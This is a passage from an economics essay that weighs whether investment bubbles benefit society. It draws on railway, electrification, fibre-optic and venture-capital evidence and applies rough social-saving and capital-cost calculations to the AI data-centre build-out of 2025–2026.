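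Lewis and Severnini also found that early access to electricity had lasting effects. They compared counties that gained a nearby power station mostly in the 1930s with those that gained one in the 1940s and 1950s. By 2000, long after both groups had full access, the early counties had 15 percent more people and 18 percent more jobs. Near cities, much of this growth was suburban, and farmland shrank. As in the county comparisons for railroads, much of the growth probably moved from elsewhere, but the results show that the timing of infrastructure can affect where growth happens for decades.

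Later programmes in poorer countries have had much weaker results. Masselus (2024) followed 41 communities in rural Rwanda for up to ten years after the grid arrived. Almost half of the households still had no connection, and connected households used little power, with no increase over time. The study concludes that the economic benefits can hardly justify the investment. Auth, in *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact*, cites similar findings from India and from a randomised trial in Kenya. The Kenyan trial measured effects only 5 to 15 months after connection, so it could have missed slower gains. The Rwandan study is less likely to have missed them because it covered a longer period.

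American farmers in the 1930s were poor too, but they could get credit for appliances and had many electric machines to choose from. The REA was also selective, because it had far more applicants than money. It rejected projects whose wholesale power cost too much for the cooperative to repay its loan. The good results from its first loans therefore come from lines that passed this test, and the lines it rejected might have done much worse.

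## The argument that bubbles are good for society

The REA refused to lend for lines that looked unlikely to repay. In a bubble, hardly anybody refuses to fund such projects, and some investors and economists think society ends up better off. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, made this argument at a technology conference in Turin in October 2025. He accepted that AI was in a bubble (Paoli, 2025, *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI's Sam Altman*) and noted that investors were giving billions of dollars to teams of six people with no product. But he called it an "industrial" bubble, unlike the banking bubble that ended in 2008, and expected "immense" benefits to society (Free Malaysia Today, 2025, *AI in an 'industrial bubble' but will benefit society, says Bezos*).

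Female Invest's *Jeff Bezos hails AI boom as 'good' kind of bubble* describes two precedents that Bezos gave. Fibre-optic cable from the dot-com years outlasted many of the companies that laid it, and the biotech boom of the 1990s ended in a bust but left life-saving drugs. He conceded that in such excitement every experiment gets funded and investors struggle to tell good ideas from bad. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports his view that society still gains once the winners emerge.

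The economist Carlota Perez supplied much of the theory behind this argument in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides each technological revolution into two periods. During *installation*, speculators pay for infrastructure and experiments, many of which lose money. A crash follows, and then during *deployment* the rest of the economy puts the new technology to use. In Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson takes her to mean that the bubbles around railways, electricity and the car were necessary rather than regrettable. Perez expects AI to follow the same pattern. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," she says in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025).

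William Janeway, an economist and former venture capitalist, speaks of "productive bubbles". In an article quoted in *Ai, Britain's 1846 Railway Mania and Tulips* (2025), he argues that railroads, electrification and the internet all needed huge investments in infrastructure before anyone had found profitable uses for them. In *Boom* (2024), the writers Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue that bubbles also help companies coordinate. A chipmaker, a power company and a software firm may each wait for the others to commit, but shared enthusiasm gets them all to act at once. They add that a bubble funds many attempts at the same problem in parallel, so the successful one arrives sooner.

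Some of these claims are weaker than they look. The housing bubble before 2008 also left houses behind. The British boom of the 1860s and the American one before 1873 were industrial, and both hurt lenders badly because debt had paid for so much of the building. So what a bubble pays for doesn't alone determine how much damage its end will do. Janeway recognises this in *In Search of the AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals* (Project Syndicate, 2025), where he writes that the impact of an AI bubble depends on whether it spills over from financial markets into the broader economy.

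Perez's pattern is based on a few technological revolutions, all of which succeeded. The United States had financial crises in 1873, 1893, 1907 and 1929, so almost any technology of the period developed close to a crash. Electric motors raised factory productivity before the 1929 crash, not after it. A golden age also does not always follow a crash. *In the Press*, a page on Carlota Perez's website, includes a May 2026 article by Lü Peng, who warns that if a technology never becomes good enough to be viable, the bursting of its bubble is an endpoint.

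### Why investors might build too little

The economic case for bubbles doesn't depend on Perez's history. It rests on the fact that innovators can't keep most of the value they create. Harford explains this with the "alchemist's fallacy", in which somebody who learns to turn lead into gold expects to get rich, but once everybody knows the trick, gold is worth little more than lead and its buyers get the benefit. If investors foresee this, they will turn down projects that would benefit society, and a bubble could offset this underinvestment by making them too hopeful.

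The economist William Nordhaus estimated what share of the gains from innovation went to innovators as extra profit in the American economy, excluding farming and government, from 1948 to 2001. Harford gives his answer as 3.7 percent, which means everybody else got 96.3 percent, or 26 times as much as the innovators. The estimate in an earlier version of the study was 2.2 percent, the figure in Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004).

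The 2.2 percent is based on Nordhaus's estimate that innovators at first capture about 7 percent of the gain, and his judgment that this share shrinks by about 20 percent a year as rivals catch up. If an innovation saves the economy 100 a year forever, the savings are worth 100 ÷ 0.09 = 1,111 today at a discount rate of 9 percent. The innovator gets 7 in the first year, then 5.6, then 4.5, and so on, which is worth 7 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20) = 24 today, or 2.2 percent of the total. If rivals copied more slowly, so that the innovator's share shrank by only 8 percent a year, the innovator would capture 3.7 percent.

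### A project that ruins its owners

Take three projects that each cost 10, and suppose the firm keeps 1 of every 27 units of value it creates.

| Total value | Firm keeps | Firm's gain or loss | Society's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 20 | +10 | +530 |
| 81 | 3 | −7 | +71 |
| 5.4 | 0.2 | −9.8 | −4.6 |

Careful investors fund only the project worth 540. They refuse the one worth 81 because it would lose them most of their money, so society forgoes 71. If a mania makes investors expect four times the true profits, they think the project worth 81 will return 12, so they build it and lose 7, while society gains 71. They still refuse the project worth 5.4, which they would build only if they exaggerated its profits fiftyfold.

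In real manias, investors are worse at telling good projects from bad, as Bezos admits. But even if they can't tell the last two projects apart, one success worth 81 offsets fifteen failures that lose 5.4 each. This is the strongest argument for bubbles, and with spillovers of 26 to 1 it is very hard to rebut.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on that ratio. If the firm keeps half the value of a project that costs 10 and creates 16, it gets 8 and loses 2, while society gains 6. Careful investors still make a mistake by refusing the project, but a small one, and one such success offsets only one failure worth 5.4.

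### What the 3.7 percent covers

Nordhaus's figure is an average over the innovations behind half a century of productivity growth, including the transistor and the container ship. Neither this average nor American railroad investors' 7 percent share of the gains measures what the last projects in a boom were worth.

Nordhaus's calculation also measures the returns to new ideas, not to buildings and machines. A company that builds a standard power station isn't giving away an invention, and most of the value it can't keep is the ordinary benefit that buyers get from any purchase. Infrastructure can have spillovers of its own, as rural power lines and railways did, but Nordhaus's calculation gives no reason to think they are 26 times the owners' earnings. Applying his ratio to the whole cost of a building boom mistakenly treats ordinary construction as innovation.

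Nordhaus suggested that innovators accept such a small share partly because they are too optimistic, according to Cafe Hayek. If so, some projects that a realistic investor would refuse went ahead even without a bubble, which leaves less underinvestment for a bubble to correct.

NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* describes his own example from the dot-com years, which shows how the small share can cause a bubble. Suppose the "new economy" made up 5 percent of output and its productivity growth jumped from 5 to 15 percent a year. Society would gain about $75 billion a year at first. If the companies could keep 90 percent of the gains, that would justify a rise of about $6 trillion in the value of their shares, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 2.2 percent, it would justify a rise of only about $150 billion. So investors can be right about a technology and still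 lose nearly everything if they overestimate how much of the gains companies will keep.

### Copying and races

Firms can also invest too much, even without a bubble. Suppose a discovery is worth 100 to society, any competent laboratory could make it for 10, and the first to do so earns 60. If five laboratories enter with equal chances of winning, each spends 10 for an expected return of 12. Each bet is sensible, but together the laboratories spend 50 on a discovery that one could have made for 10, so society gains 50 instead of 90. A bubble that raises the expected prize attracts still more laboratories.

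Hobart and Huber would reply that the extra laboratories aren't wasted if nobody knows which approach will work, or if five teams would find the answer years earlier than one. That is true of real experiments, but much less true of five companies using the same approach, or of the promoters in the 1860s who planned railways mainly to sell them to a frightened competitor.

Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, estimated how American companies' sales respond to research by other firms. A company's sales were about 0.2 percent lower when its competitors had a 10 percent larger stock of research, and about 1.7 percent higher when firms working on related technologies did. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the benefit of learning from others seems to outweigh the harm from competition, which supports the defenders of booms.

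### Start-ups that got money in hot markets

The best evidence on what booms fund comes from venture capital, money given to young companies in exchange for a share of ownership. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first funding between 1985 and 2004 and recorded what had become of them by the end of 2010. They compared quarters in which investors funded many start-ups with quarters in which they funded fewer.

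| | Active quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Citations per patent, for companies that went public | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Companies funded in hot markets failed more often, but their successes were bigger, as one would expect from riskier bets. If hot markets simply funded worse companies, the survivors should have been worse too. The same investors changed what they funded from one period to the next, so the result doesn't just reflect unskilled investors entering late. The pattern was strongest among experienced investors, while less experienced ones had the failures without successes of the same size.

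Good ideas might both attract money and be risky. To separate the effect of money from that of ideas, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. These funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with the state of new technology. But pension funds and university endowments tend to decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so when they put in more, some of it reaches venture capital. Start-ups funded because of this extra money were also riskier, and the effect was larger than in the simple comparison. The method doesn't separate the two effects perfectly, because buyout funds may also raise more when investors are optimistic about everything.

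The extra start-ups funded in active quarters did much worse than the averages in the table suggest. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan in an interview that in hot times, all the projects that would have been funded anyway still get money, and more radical ones do too. If that is literally true, 95 of the 213 start-ups funded in an active quarter would also have been funded in a quiet one. If those 95 did as well as start-ups usually do in quiet quarters, about 43 percent of the other 118 failed and about 8 percent went public.

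Whether they were worth funding depends on the value of that 8 percent. The raw gap in value is misleading because companies go public at different points in the stock market's cycle. After adjusting for the year, the industry and the company's size, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf estimate that companies funded in a busy quarter were worth $54 million more than those funded in a slow one, about a sixth of the average value. Their lower chance of going public would roughly cancel that gain. Hot markets therefore don't seem to have been better for investors, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only the most experienced investors made money on the riskier companies.

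Citations matter more for society, since a citation is a sign that somebody else built on the work. Successful companies from active quarters had about 50 percent more citations per patent. This is evidence in favour of booms, but it leaves out the nine in ten companies that never went public.

A separate theoretical paper by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf offers a reason why novel companies might especially need hot markets. Suppose a start-up needs 5 now and 5 later. After the first 5, there is a one-in-five chance of good news, which would make the company worth 60; otherwise it is worth nothing. An investor who can wait for the news before paying the second 5 expects a profit of 0.2 × 55 − 5 = 6. If there is a 60 percent chance that funding will have dried up by then, the investor expects a loss of 0.6. Paying all 10 at the start removes that risk, but the investor can no longer stop after bad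 news, so the expected profit is only 2. For a safer company with a nine-in-ten chance of good news, paying everything up front reduces the expected profit very little. Investors who fear that funding will dry up are therefore less willing to back the most uncertain ideas, and become more willing when money is abundant.

By the same reasoning, if hot markets help unusual companies, the cold markets that follow should harm them by cutting off their funding, so a full account has to include both. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, a review of this research by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, treats busts as well as booms as forces that shape which companies get money.

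### Patents in bubbles

Haddad and colleagues studied larger companies, using more than a million patents and the movement of share prices in the days after each was granted. They counted an industry as being in a bubble when its shares had at least doubled and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points in two years, and had risen by more than half in five years. This gave 74 cases between 1962 and 2017, each of them one industry in one year. They acknowledge that some of these may have been sound booms.

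During bubbles, inventors received about 15 percent more patents in a given field. Investors valued each patent about 30 percent more highly, and a company's patents for the year 40 to 50 percent more highly. Yet companies' sales, profits and productivity over the next five years rose no more than they would have after similar patents in normal times. This partly supports the defenders of bubbles, because the additional patents didn't come at the expense of usefulness to their owners, although shareholders overpaid.

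Investors also paid less attention to competition during bubbles. A company's shares normally fall when its rivals innovate, but in bubbles they barely moved, although the company's sales suffered just as much. Haddad and colleagues explain this by supposing that investors disagree about which company will win. Each company's shareholders believe in their own choice, so they don't mark it down when a rival improves. Every contender can then raise money as though it were the likely winner, which encourages companies to race each other.

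They use their model to work out how a government should tax or subsidise each new firm:

tax rate = 1 − (1 + spillover) × (true value ÷ market value)

Here the spillover is the effect on others as a share of the new firm's true value. If a firm takes 30 from its rivals for every 100 it earns, and investors overvalue it by 40 percent, the tax should be 1 − 0.7 ÷ 1.4, or 50 percent. In their main model the only spillover is this harm to rivals, so the formula always gives a tax. But the formula also works for gains. If others gain 40 for every 100 the firm earns, the tax is 1 − 1.4 ÷ 1.4, or zero, because a 40 percent overvaluation leads to the right amount of investment. If others gain more than 40, the government should subsidise new firms even during the bubble.

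The theory doesn't settle whether bubbles are good for society. Defenders and critics mostly disagree about the size of the spillover from the extra projects. Share prices don't show it, because in a bubble they don't reflect the effects on other firms.

### People, materials and fraud

Part of what investors lose in a bubble goes to the people who sold them the shares, but the engineers' time and the materials used in the boom can't be recovered. The economist Servaas Storm's main complaint about AI in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (Storm, 2025) is that it wastes scarce resources, which he considers a more fundamental problem than the crash he expects. He gives the example of Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in July 2025 without a product or a customer and declined to tell investors what it was going to build.

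How much society loses from that depends on what the people would otherwise have done. The website EconoFact describes an explosion in pay for leading AI researchers. High pay is only a transfer, but it draws talented people out of other fields, where their work might also have had spillovers. Haddad and colleagues cite research by Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray that also found distortions in workers' careers. In a slump, society would lose much less from the same hiring, because more of the people and machines would otherwise have been idle.

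Fraud can also turn a transfer of money into a waste of resources. George Hudson paid dividends to existing railway shareholders out of money he had just raised from new ones, and had companies he controlled buy his own shares at inflated prices. In themselves, these schemes only moved money from some people to others, but the false dividends made failing lines look profitable, which kept labour and iron going into them.

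### Whether railways are a guide to AI

Harford asked Quinn, Quinn's co-author John Turner and Odlyzko whether bubbles are good for society, and they were less optimistic than supporters of the idea. Quinn says Britain's inefficient railway network still causes problems today. That concern applies less to AI, because a badly planned railway route lasts for centuries, whereas Storm expects AI chips to be economically obsolete within two or three years. But if Storm is right, Bezos's comparison with fibre-optic cable is also weak, because the benefits of AI investment would have to arrive before the equipment is out of date.

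Quinn is reassured that bubbles do little harm when banks aren't involved, and Harford suggests this may be true of AI too. Storm doubts it because he expects AI companies to fund their building increasingly with debt.

Odlyzko rejects the comparison between railways and AI. He told Harford that people in the 1840s at least knew how railways worked and what they were for, while with generative AI "we are losing contact with reality." Janeway makes a similar observation, that investors pay for infrastructure before anyone knows its best use, but he sees it as an argument in favour of bubbles.

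Odlyzko's own research suggests one answer to him, since investors in the 1840s understood trains well and still badly misjudged the traffic. Another is that customers had found more uses for AI by 2026. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cite growing revenue, adoption by businesses and evidence of higher productivity, and conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in parts of it, such as privately held model developers and speculative data centres. Their evidence weakens the charge that nobody knows what the technology is for, but not Odlyzko's warning about investors, since they also stress that a technology can transform the economy and still attract too much capital.

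### When the argument holds

Suppose a boom adds 100 of spending that careful investors would have refused, and the investors eventually recover 40. For society to break even, everyone else must gain at least 60 from the extra spending, or 1.5 times what the investors recover. If the crash also costs the economy 20 in lost output, everyone else must gain at least 80, or twice what the investors recover. These targets are easy to meet for a new idea that anybody can copy, but very hard for a second railway between the same towns.

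The argument is strongest for experiments, because nobody can pick the winners in advance. The venture capital firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, near the height of the dot-com bubble, and its stake was later worth $4 billion. A partner at a rival firm, Bessemer, turned down a chance to meet the founders. When experts are this unreliable, it makes sense to fund many small attempts, since each failure costs little and may teach somebody something.

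The case for extra capacity of a kind that already exists is weaker. Such capacity benefits society only if it lasts until customers need it, relieves a shortage that holds up other investment, or lowers prices enough to attract new users. When prices fall, only the additional use is a gain to society, because the owners lose whatever customers save on their existing use.

The losses also have to fall on people who can bear them, as they mostly did in Britain in the 1840s, when shareholders rather than banks had paid for the railway lines.

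Finally, the argument holds only if there is no cheaper way to get the same result. A government that knows which investments produce spillovers can fund them directly, as the REA did with its cheap loans and as research grants do for ideas. Defenders of bubbles can fairly reply that governments seldom spend on this scale and are no better than venture capital firms like Bessemer at spotting the next Google. That reply is persuasive for unproven technologies, but much less so for power lines and data centres, where it is easier to find out who needs the capacity before building it.

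## The AI build-out measured against the historical cases

Five companies do most of the building for AI: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent, Alphabet. They spend mainly on data centres, buildings full of computers that supply the computing capacity, or *compute*, to train and run AI systems. Their capital spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The paper puts 2026 spending at about $755 billion, based mostly on the companies' own forecasts, and estimates $1,090 billion for 2027.

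The forecasts have gone up since. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by the end of October 2026, the four largest spenders alone expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion that year. Oracle's $65 billion would bring the total to roughly $800 billion.

### The share of GDP

Estimates of the boom's share of American GDP range from 2 to 3.6 percent, mostly because people count different things. The investment firm Apollo got 2 percent for 2026 from an early forecast of $646 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Wachter and Wachter's figure of $755 billion is 2.4 percent of GDP.

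The largest figure, 3.6 percent of GDP a year, comes from Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution. It averages spending over 2025 to 2032 and covers all the data centres that companies plan to build in the United States, whoever owns them, along with their power supply. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and one gigawatt is enough for about 850,000 American homes. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a gigawatt at $41 billion and expects 183 gigawatts to open by 2032, for a total of $7.5 trillion. Spending before 2032 on data centres that will open later brings the total to $10.3 trillion.

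Other versions of the paper give different figures. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gives $8.2 trillion and 2.8 percent because it included 200 gigawatts and left out later projects. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, reports $9 trillion and 3.2 percent, probably from an intermediate draft.

The companies also report worldwide spending, which is not directly comparable with American GDP. To estimate American spending, the research group Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of these companies' investment is in the United States. The table applies that share, and one row also subtracts the 2022 level of spending, which paid for Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing.

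| What the figure covers | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Five companies worldwide, 2025 | 1.2% |
| Five companies worldwide, 2026 | 2.4% |
| Five companies, American part, 2026 | 1.7% |
| Five companies, American part above the 2022 level, 2026 | 1.3% |
| All American AI data centres, yearly average 2025–2032 | 3.6% |
| American railroads, yearly average 1865–1890 | 2.2–2.4% |

The rows for the five companies leave out smaller builders and some leased data centres, so the American figure for 2026 is probably around 2 percent. That is close to the railroads' average and well below their peak of nearly 5 percent in the early 1870s. AI will overtake the railroads' average only if companies carry out their plans. Even then, eight years at 3.6 percent would total 29 percent of a year's GDP, compared with 55 percent for 25 years of railroad building at 2.2 percent.

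### Shortage now, perhaps a glut later

Customers could not get all the compute they wanted in late 2026. Microsoft's chief financial officer told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft spent less than planned because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Google handled about 330 times as much AI text in May 2026 as two years earlier.

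*What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the shortage of data centers is temporary and that companies will end up building more than customers need. The forecasts it cites from the bank Morgan Stanley still show a shortage in the next two years, with demand for 56 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027 against 51 gigawatts opening, and demand for 86 gigawatts in 2028 against 68 opening. But the 2028 shortage would disappear if demand came in 21 percent below the forecast, and British railway promoters' traffic forecasts were often wrong by a factor of two.

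A shortage also doesn't show that the building will be profitable, because selling below cost can create excess demand. Meta told investors that its AI system Muse was very expensive to run, but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make a profit possible once revenue had grown. AI developers also buy much of their compute with investors' money, so demand would fall if that funding stopped.

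Revenue is a better test. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the industry will need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to give investors the return they expect (reported in Schneider, 2026, *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*). OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent developers, together earn about $100 billion a year, which would have to grow by about 80 percent a year to reach that total. If American GDP grows by 5 percent a year, $3.7 trillion would be almost 9 percent of it in 2032, though some of the revenue would come from abroad.

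Revenue has been growing faster than that. Anthropic's rose from $1.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to MacCarthy. So there was no glut at the end of 2026, and whether one follows depends on growth that nobody can forecast well.

### How long the assets last

The defence of past booms relies on what they left behind. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar argues that the AI boom will leave much less. Railroad track from the 1880s was still in use in the 1920s, and power stations from the 1920s lasted 40 to 50 years. Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips last one to three years.

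| Asset | Estimated useful life |
|---|---|
| Railroad routes | 40 years or more |
| Power stations and lines of the 1920s | 40 to 50 years |
| Fibre-optic cable of the 1990s | 25 years so far |
| Data-centre buildings | 7 to 40 years (Alphabet's accounts) |
| AI servers | 6 years (Alphabet's accounts), 4 (Wachter and Wachter), 1 to 3 (Kshirsagar) |

A data centre combines assets from both ends of this table. Van Nieuwerburgh's typical 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computers, $2.2 billion for the building and its cooling, and $0.4 billion for the power connection. If a company built it four years too early and the computers became worthless in that time, the building, cooling and power connection, which cost $2.6 billion, would still be useful. For railways the proportions were closer to the reverse, because more of the money went into land, cuttings and bridges,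 which outlasted several sets of rails.

A data center's power connection may be worth more than it cost. Getting one can take several years, and Van Nieuwerburgh describes electricity supply as the main limit on building in many places. The connection can also serve customers outside AI, but only those who can move to where it is.

Kshirsagar's estimate for chips may be too pessimistic from society's point of view. A chip is worth running as long as its work is worth more than its electricity. A gigawatt of computers running all year uses about $0.6 billion of electricity at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, while the computers themselves cost about $7 billion a year if they last four years. An old chip that needed several times as much electricity for each task would therefore still be cheaper to run than a new one would be to buy. During a power shortage, a company would do better to use the old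 chip's electricity for a new one. In a glut there would be power to spare, and the collapse in resale prices that Kshirsagar predicts would hurt the chips' sellers but let researchers or small companies use them cheaply, at least until they broke down.

### The fibre-optic cable of the 1990s

People who defend the AI boom usually point to fibre-optic cable. Cheap finance, new technology and inflated forecasts of internet traffic led rival American companies to lay long-distance networks side by side. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) puts capital spending by listed telecommunications companies at $47 billion in 1995, $121 billion in 2000 and $49 billion in 2002. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies failed.

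In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that companies were using less than 3 percent of the fibre in the ground. That figure overstates the waste. Most of the cost of a cable is digging the trench, so companies sensibly put in far more strands than they needed at the time. Marciniak also cites the economist Christiaan Hogendorn, who separated the routes that companies physically owned from those they had only leased or swapped. By that measure, fewer companies had built surplus networks than the usual figures suggested.

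If traffic doubled every year, filling the other 97 percent would have taken about five years. Many strands took longer to fill, because new equipment let each one carry much more. But the fibre did not wear out while it sat unused, and much of it is still in use. Waiting five years at 5 percent interest adds 28 percent to the cost of an asset, whereas five idle years would cost the owner of a set of AI chips nearly the whole price.

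Fibre is a good precedent for the buildings and power connections, which make up about a third of the cost of an AI data centre, but a poor one for the rest. Even the fibre boom doesn't show that society gained from the surplus, because the internet would have had some cable without the boom, and companies could have dug most of the surplus routes later, when traffic needed them.

### A social saving for AI

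The next best alternative to a railroad was a boat or a wagon. The alternative to AI as a whole is mostly people doing the same work with older software. The alternative to the extra data centres built in a boom is AI with less compute, which means smaller models, longer waits, and *open-weight* models, which are published for anyone to run. Marciniak notes that the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones narrowed substantially in 2024, which makes the alternative to the most expensive systems fairly good.

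Marciniak describes two experiments on how much time AI saves on particular tasks. In one, 453 professionals did short writing tasks, and those with access to ChatGPT took 40 percent less time and did better work. In the other, 5,172 customer-support workers resolved 15 percent more issues per hour with an AI assistant, which means about 13 percent less time per issue.

Suppose that some tasks would cost 5 percent of GDP without AI, and that AI cuts this by 30 percent, before counting the cost of the AI itself. The social saving is then 1.5 percent of GDP a year, or about $470 billion in an economy of $31.5 trillion.

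The yearly cost of AI's capital consists of depreciation and interest. About $67 of every $100 invested goes to computers, which lose $16.70 in value a year if they last four years. The other $33 goes to buildings and power equipment, which lose $1.30 a year if they last 25 years. Interest at 5 percent adds $5, for a total of $23 a year. The five companies will have spent about $1.36 trillion from 2024 to 2026, so the yearly cost is about $313 billion, or 1.0 percent of GDP. Electricity adds only about a fifteenth more.

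| Assumptions | Saving, % of GDP | Cost of capital, % of GDP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Cost cut of 10 percent | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Tasks worth 15 percent of GDP | 4.5 | 1.0 | +3.5 |
| Computers last two years | 1.5 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Computers last six years | 1.5 | 0.8 | +0.7 |
| Return of 15 percent instead of 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | +0.1 |
| 183 gigawatts of new data centres, in 2032 | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.6 |

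The share of the economy that AI can help with matters most, but nobody knows how large it is. In the last row, companies build everything in Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast and GDP grows by 5 percent a year. To cover the cost of that much capital, AI would have to cut costs by 30 percent on tasks worth almost 14 percent of GDP. The spending up to 2026 is therefore fairly easy to justify, but the spending planned for the following six years is justified only if AI spreads far more widely.

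The calculation is rough. It counts the whole cost of data centres against Americans, although the centres also serve other countries, and it leaves out the developers' research and salaries. As with railroads, some people use AI only because it is cheap, so the social saving overstates the gain. If the elasticity of demand is −1 and cost falls by 30 percent, the rise in consumer surplus is 83 percent of the social saving, so the gain would be about 1.25 percent of GDP. The method also misses anything that was impossible before AI, such as new medicines, where the true gain could be much larger than the estimate.

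None of the rows shows whether the last data centres are worth building. Users put scarce compute to its most valuable uses first, so later capacity tends to add less value. If half of the capital in the first row would have produced 1.2 of the 1.5 points of saving, the other half adds only 0.3 points and costs 0.5. The full build-out would still have a net gain of 0.5 points, but society would be better off with half as much capital, which would have a net gain of 0.7.

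### Acemoglu's forecast

The economist Daron Acemoglu used the same logic in 2024 to forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by only about 0.7 percent over ten years. He estimated that AI could profitably do tasks making up about 4.6 percent of the economy within a decade, and multiplied that share by an average cost saving of about 15 percent. He based the cost saving on experiments like the two above, in which AI cut labour costs by about 27 percent on average, and on labour's share of the cost of the work, which is a little over half.

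On Acemoglu's numbers, the capital that companies had bought by 2026 would not pay for itself, because it costs about 1.0 percent of GDP a year, more than the estimated gain. Comparing the two is reasonable because the experiments measured workers' time and did not subtract the cost of the AI. But the result depends on the 4.6 percent share of tasks, which Acemoglu based on what AI could do in about 2023. The systems of 2026 can do much longer and harder tasks. Tripling the share while keeping the same cost saving would give a gain of about 2.1 percent, about twice the cost of the capital.

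### Reading productivity from investment

Wachter and Wachter use the scale of AI investment to infer how much more productive AI has made companies' capital. They reason that profit-seeking companies would invest this much only if the gain were large.

The calculation starts from the companies' 2022 spending of $155 billion. If computers last four years and that spending only replaced what wore out, the companies' AI capital was worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the companies will have spent $2,452 billion. About $1,400 billion of that replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest increases the stock to about $1,670 billion, 2.7 times what it was. In the model, the amount of capital a company wants rises in proportion to productivity, so productivity in the AI industry must also have risen to 2.7 times its earlier level.

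This one jump would add about 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, seven times Acemoglu's ten-year figure. Wachter and Wachter also allow for a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. If both occur, the extra growth reaches 58 points.

These results can't be used as evidence that the investment is justified, because the method assumes that it is. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method finds the improvement managers believe in, and that managers can be wrong. They note that everyone might be too optimistic about the technology, or that each company might be investing to win a market that only one or two of them can win.

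The telecommunications boom shows how the method fails. A researcher in 2000 could have seen spending rise from $47 billion to $121 billion and concluded that telecommunications capital had become far more productive, but two years later spending had fallen back to its starting level. The results for individual companies are also suspicious. Oracle's spending implies that productivity rose 6.1 times and Amazon's that it rose 2.0 times, although they buy similar computers to do similar work. More likely, Oracle is making a bigger bet from a smaller base.

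Wachter and Wachter's work is still useful because it shows what must happen for the investors to be right. If AI raises output by no more than Acemoglu expected, the companies have made one of the largest investment mistakes in history.

### Who keeps the gains

Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that railroads kept about 7 percent of the gains they produced, and William Nordhaus's figure for innovators in general was lower. Kshirsagar thinks AI companies could keep much more, for three reasons. Regulators eventually capped what railroads and power companies could charge, but nobody caps the price of AI. A railroad could not see which farms were doing best, but a company that runs its customers' AI can see which products are succeeding. And railroads seldom went into farming, while Microsoft and Google already sell software in competition with their customers.

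The second and third reasons are more convincing than the first. AI companies charge by the amount of text a model handles, much as railroads charged by the ton. Sellers who charge this way can take a larger share of a customer's profit only by raising the price, which has been hard because they compete with several large rivals and open-weight models. A glut would make raising prices even harder. Kshirsagar accepts that open-weight models could spread the gains widely and thinks governments should therefore support them.

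If Kshirsagar is right, the argument for bubbles is weaker, because a company that keeps most of the value it creates has enough reason to invest without a mania.

So far consumers seem to be getting a good deal. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would need to go without generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, or $97 billion a year for about 82 million users, which is 0.3 percent of GDP. People's answers to such questions are only a rough guide to their behaviour, and the figure is for AI as a whole, so it is little help in estimating the value of extra capacity. It also covers 2024, before most of the spending, and would probably be higher at 2026 prices and levels of use.

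Evidence from businesses is less clear. Marciniak cites a study showing that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI, even those with the best records, lost work and income after ChatGPT and image generators came out. In a social saving calculation, the client's saving and the freelancer's loss roughly cancel out, so society gains only the labour that AI frees, and only if the freelancer finds other work.

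Federal Reserve (2026) staff note that heavy investment ahead of measurable productivity gains is typical of general purpose technologies, as it was for electricity. An article published by the IMF (2026) argues that GDP overstates AI's immediate contribution, because it counts the huge outlays on data centres, and understates its wider contribution, because it misses productivity gains elsewhere. So claims that AI "drove" American growth in 2025 don't show whether the boom paid off. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft credits AI investment with essentially all the growth in the fourth quarter, and Wachter and Wachter credit it with about a fifth of the growth over the year to that quarter. Both figures measure spending, and a data centre that nobody used would have raised GDP just as much while companies were building it.

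### How much of it is debt

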